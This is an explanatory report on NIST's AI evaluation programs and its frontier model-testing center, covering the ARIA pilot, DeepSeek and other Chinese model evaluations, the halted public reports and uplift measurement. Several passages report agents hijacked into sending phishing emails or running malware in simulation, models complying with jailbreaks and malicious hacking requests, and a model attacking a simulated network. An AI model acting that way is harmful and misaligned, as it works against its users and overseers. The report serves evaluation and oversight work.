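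NIST advises having red teams search constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against whatever they find, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but the long record of broken defenses supports it better than the proof does.

### The ARIA pilot

NIST's program for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines how AI applications behave when people use them. For the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, evaluated seven applications from five organizations. They used three scenarios, each a harmless task that stood in for a more serious danger:

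- **TV Spoilers:** the application should discuss a television series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- **Meal Planner:** it should respect a user's diet and preferences. This stood in for risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- **Pathfinder:** it should give factual travel advice. This stood in for the tendency of AI models to state falsehoods with confidence.

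NIST tested applications at three levels. In model tests, NIST gave the application a fixed list of prompts: three for television, eight for meals and five for travel. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its guardrails. In field tests, people used it as they might in ordinary life. An application could fail by withholding permitted information as well as by releasing prohibited information, so one that refused everything would not have scored well.

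Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk, and combined them into an overall score. NIST researchers explain the method in *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), using data on three of the applications from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. The table gives NIST's published scores for these applications.

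| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tests | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field tests | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three levels, which are model tests, red teaming and field tests. For the meal planner, annotators' answers to five questions about the model tests produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95. Their mean, 6.30, became the overall score because red teaming and field tests both scored lower. Averaging the three levels would have given 4.16. Taking the maximum is cautious because good results at one level cannot hide bad results at another, but here eight scripted prompts, most of them about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, determined the application's result.

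People who used the same meal planner in the field tests were fairly happy with it, and it scored only 2.03 on their own ratings. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed errors the annotators caught, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The pilot was too small to determine which explanation is correct, and the answer matters a great deal to a company considering the product.

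NIST warns against comparing the three applications because their tasks differed and the scores are reported without margins of error. The results also depend on how the annotators work. In NIST's main set of annotations, annotators reported a guardrail violation in 185 judgments and none in 445, so 29 percent of the clear answers reported a violation. In a smaller, calibrated set, the figures were 49 and 218, or 18 percent. Neither percentage estimates how often ordinary users would encounter violations, since some testers were trying to cause them.

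NIST calls the overall result a risk score, but under the AI RMF's definition of risk it is closer to a performance score, because the pilot did not estimate how often failures would occur among real customers or weight them by severity. A dangerous allergen in a recipe counted no more than a dull suggestion. The scores cover only validity and reliability, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. After the tests were over, NIST decided which questions would count toward the scores.

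The stand-in scenarios are another weak point, because an application that avoids revealing the end of a television series may not protect medical records as carefully. More recent NIST work tries to base tests on actual uses of AI. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) collected six uses from specialists in financial services, including call center support and reports of suspicious transactions. A language model expanded these into 107 detailed test scenarios, and people reviewed the results at each stage. The researchers have not yet used the scenarios to evaluate a system. NIST also published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026, according to its *Search Publications by* page, so other organizations can try the method on their own products.

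### The red-teaming report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The exercise was part of ARIA, in collaboration with Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never released the resulting report, reportedly for political reasons.

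One participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), gives a similar account. It confirms that the team wrote a report on the weaknesses it had found, and suggests why the report was withheld by noting that this was January 2025, when Trump succeeded Biden. That motive is inferred only from the timing, so it is less certain than the report's existence. The new administration did not suppress all such work, since NIST published both the attack taxonomy and the ARIA pilot later that year. Without the report, though, developers of other systems with the same weaknesses lost a chance to learn about them.

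Estimating risk from the 139 discoveries would also require knowing how many attempts failed and how much harm each success could do.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's newest program, the AI Technology Evaluation, is more conventional. Launched in July 2026, it grades models' performance in selected areas using data that NIST keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first areas are quantum science, genomics and public safety.

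Secret test data guard against a common problem with public tests, whose questions and answers may appear in the vast amounts of internet text that developers use to train models. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60 questions in a test of 100, and the answers to 20 of the others were in its training data. It could score 80 on that test but should score about 60 on unpublished questions, so a buyer who relied on the higher score would overestimate how well the model handles new problems.

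Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they are fair or whether the official answers are correct. They have to trust NIST, which probably has a better claim to that trust than most organizations, since it has its own experts in these fields and does not sell AI models. The questions may also not stay secret. If NIST tests a model on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to record them, so the agency would need to control access carefully or keep writing new ones.

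The resulting scores measure only performance. A model that scores high in genomics could advance medical research but also, in the wrong hands, threaten biosecurity, and the score alone does not show which effect is larger. That depends partly on how much the model helps people do dangerous things they could not have done without it, which is for NIST's model-testing center to assess.

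## The center that tests advanced AI models

Staff at NIST's model-testing center check the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The center mostly examines the models themselves, sometimes before their public release, whereas the ARIA pilot examined finished applications built on models.

### The three names

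The Commerce Department created the Center in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained at the time, according to The Daily Signal, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no regulatory power. The Center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, following Trump's order on terminology.

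The June 2025 change altered the Center's priorities. Trump's action plan called for it to compare American models with Chinese ones, track the adoption of foreign models, and look for security flaws and political influence in them. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

The technical work changed less. AISI was already studying how attackers hijack AI agents, and CAISI later built a private test for this. AISI's partnership with the company Scale AI, which began in February 2025, produced a chemistry test twenty months later.

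### Access by agreement

No federal law requires developers to submit their models to the Center, so it depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, which AISI signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, AISI and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

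The Center has much more access to models than an ordinary customer does. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The staff ran the capability tests with "system-level safeguards" switched off, meaning the filters around a model, which are separate from the refusals it learned in training. With the filters on, a low score on a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill or that a filter stopped it.

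The obvious weakness of such agreements is that a developer can stop cooperating. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that neither company would let the British institute test its new models. The American government probably has more leverage over companies on its own soil. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. A developer that fears such measures has a reason to cooperate with government testers.

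The public cannot easily judge the Center's agreements. In a letter to Lutnick, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna cited reports that the Center had removed documentation about them, and asked why (Khanna, 2026).

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

On 30 September 2025, the Center released its best-known publication under the name CAISI, an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. The Center tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 public and private benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

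| What the Center measured | DeepSeek model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | V3.1 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks |
| Cost at a similar level of performance | V3.1 | One American model cost 35 percent less on average |
| Hijacking of agents | R1-0528 | Agents were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
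| Jailbreaking, or tricking a model out of its refusals | R1-0528 | It answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | All three | They echoed four times as many false or misleading claims as American models |

In the hijacking tests, the attacker used instructions to try to divert an agent from its user's task, much like the email attack in NIST's taxonomy. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or ran malware, all inside a simulation.

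The cost result needs the most care. For every dollar a job cost on DeepSeek's model, it cost 65 cents on the American one, so DeepSeek's was about 54 percent more expensive, not 35 percent as MeriTalk reported. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the Center compared V3.1 with a smaller American model. That was a reasonable choice, because a buyer who needs a certain level of performance will look for the cheapest model that reaches it. But a single pairing cannot support the broader conclusion in NIST's summary that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models".

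*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the Center ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) rather than through DeepSeek's own service, which could have had extra filters. The security results are therefore most useful to a company that plans to run DeepSeek on its own servers. For that company, the natural alternative would be gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that anyone can download, but NIST's summary combines the American models in one figure. The summary also gives only ratios for hijacking and political narratives, so "four times as many" could mean 4 percent against 1 percent or 80 percent against 20 percent.

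Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The Center was more careful. According to MeriTalk, it wrote that including models in its evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, argues that the rhetoric and the election-season timing made it impossible to read the evaluation as purely technical, though the findings could still be right. The point about timing is weak, since the midterm elections were more than a year away. The complaint about rhetoric is fair, and it also applies to one of the tests. The Center checked whether models repeated Chinese Communist Party claims, which American models have little reason to do. A test of American political claims might have ranked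 the models differently.

### The last evaluation before the halt

A later report makes it harder to argue that the Center simply favors American companies. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, which NIST published on 1 May 2026, found that the model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American alternative, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive across the seven.

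The report's main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. To get a single figure from many tests, the Center used a technique from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The Center then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

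V4 Pro was level with American models about two months old by DeepSeek's own figures, but in the Center's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96 percent on the mathematics tests. V4 Pro scored much lower than GPT-5.5 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language (44 percent against 78), and on a set of hacking challenges (32 percent against 71).

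Even if DeepSeek trained on public test questions, that cannot be the whole explanation, because the hacking challenges are public too. DeepSeek may simply have reported the tests that suited it. The Center committed to its own set in advance, so it could not have picked unflattering tests afterwards. It still had to decide how to weight them, and it gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A buyer who only needed mathematics would find a much smaller lag.

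### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, that the White House was reining in the Center. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) says the instruction applied to reports on the capabilities of leading models.

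NIST still released some of the Center's evaluations after the halt. It published assessments of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, and it lists a later item on GLM-5.3. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) was therefore too broad in reporting in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research. But these evaluations all concern Chinese models. American models appear only for comparison, and the Center has published nothing since the halt comparable to its 2024 reports on Claude and o1.

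In the July reports, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. For NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), American and British testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the results probably overstate how well all of these models would do against a defended one.

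Khanna objected to a different omission, writing in August that the Center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and Communist Party talking points. Under the action plan, the Center was supposed to publish evaluations of both, as appropriate. The June halt to public reports probably does not explain the omission, because the V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May had no such results either.

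Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed account of which models can break into which systems could help attackers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted this concern in his June letter to the White House but asked it to let the Center publish where possible (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn companies away from unsafe Chinese models. The V4 Pro case is another reason to publish, because DeepSeek's own figures differed from the Center's by about six months of progress. American developers also choose which results to report.

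### The unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409 gave the new work on frontier models mainly to other agencies. According to Budd, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to run a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered", and developers may then submit them for review before release.

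The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. A lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records that month. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents despite an earlier agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

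The public does not know what part, if any, the Center plays in the framework. Its agreements and its staff's experience make some technical role plausible. Budd asked the White House to let the NSA and the Center work together, which suggests he did not assume they would.

### Measuring uplift

The Center kept publishing draft guidance during this period. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft on uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The draft, Special Publication 2400-801, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

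The basic method is to compare people with and without access to the AI. Suppose 200 volunteers with no scientific training attempt a laboratory task that is a harmless substitute for a dangerous one. Half of them, chosen at random, get a chatbot, and everyone may search the internet. Thirty of the 100 people with the chatbot succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 without it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the result is consistent with the chatbot making no difference. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 4 to 16. A small study that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

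Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more skilled or more motivated. Graders should not know which group produced the work. The comparison group also needs realistic resources, since a chatbot will look more useful compared with a textbook than with a search engine. That comparison has become harder to arrange now that search engines often provide AI answers.

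The volunteers should resemble the people the study is about, because a model might help a novice a great deal and a trained chemist hardly at all. If the model's safeguards are on, the study measures the product as sold; turning them off shows what someone who got around them could achieve. Volunteers who have never used the model may also need practice, or the study will understate the help a determined attacker could get.

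Trials of this kind are slow, so testers often use sets of questions instead. Scale published one called DualChem on 28 October 2026, the first benchmark from its partnership with the Center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes, and Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. They usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

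DualChem is useful for finding gaps in safeguards, but it does not measure uplift directly because it has no human participants. A model that is right two-thirds of the time might save a novice weeks of work or ruin the attempt with a mistake the novice cannot spot. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it sells testing services and would like to build similar benchmarks for the government in other fields.

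In October 2026 the Center also joined in publishing general practices for preparing for and responding to incidents with AI agents.

### Leadership and the White House

The Center did this work during a year of unusual leadership turnover. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility toward that company. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc and ABC News. Khanna's letter calls his departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been the Center's acting head since then.

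In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the Center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the Center. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

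The critics have the stronger case, though the formal arrangement may matter less than they suppose, since the White House did not need a new reporting line to remove Burns or halt the reports. A center with influence but no public results would also be hard to hold to account, because nobody outside could tell whether officials had altered a finding. The argument about influence still has some merit, because a test result can change a decision about a model's release only if someone with authority reads it in time, and a small office inside NIST has no such authority.

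### Money and the House bill

Congress decides the Center's funding and provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. ABC News puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for Britain, a country with far fewer frontier developers to test. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support, even though the Center tests its models. The administration requested a large increase for 2027 months before the reports of closer ties between the Center and the White House, so the Center did not need those ties to win the administration's support for more funding.

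A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put the Center into law, so that a later administration could not abolish it without Congress. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because the right figure was not yet clear. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the Center could hire.

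The bill would rename the Center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It needs the approval of the full House and the Senate. It had not become law by late November, when the Center was still publishing as CAISSI.
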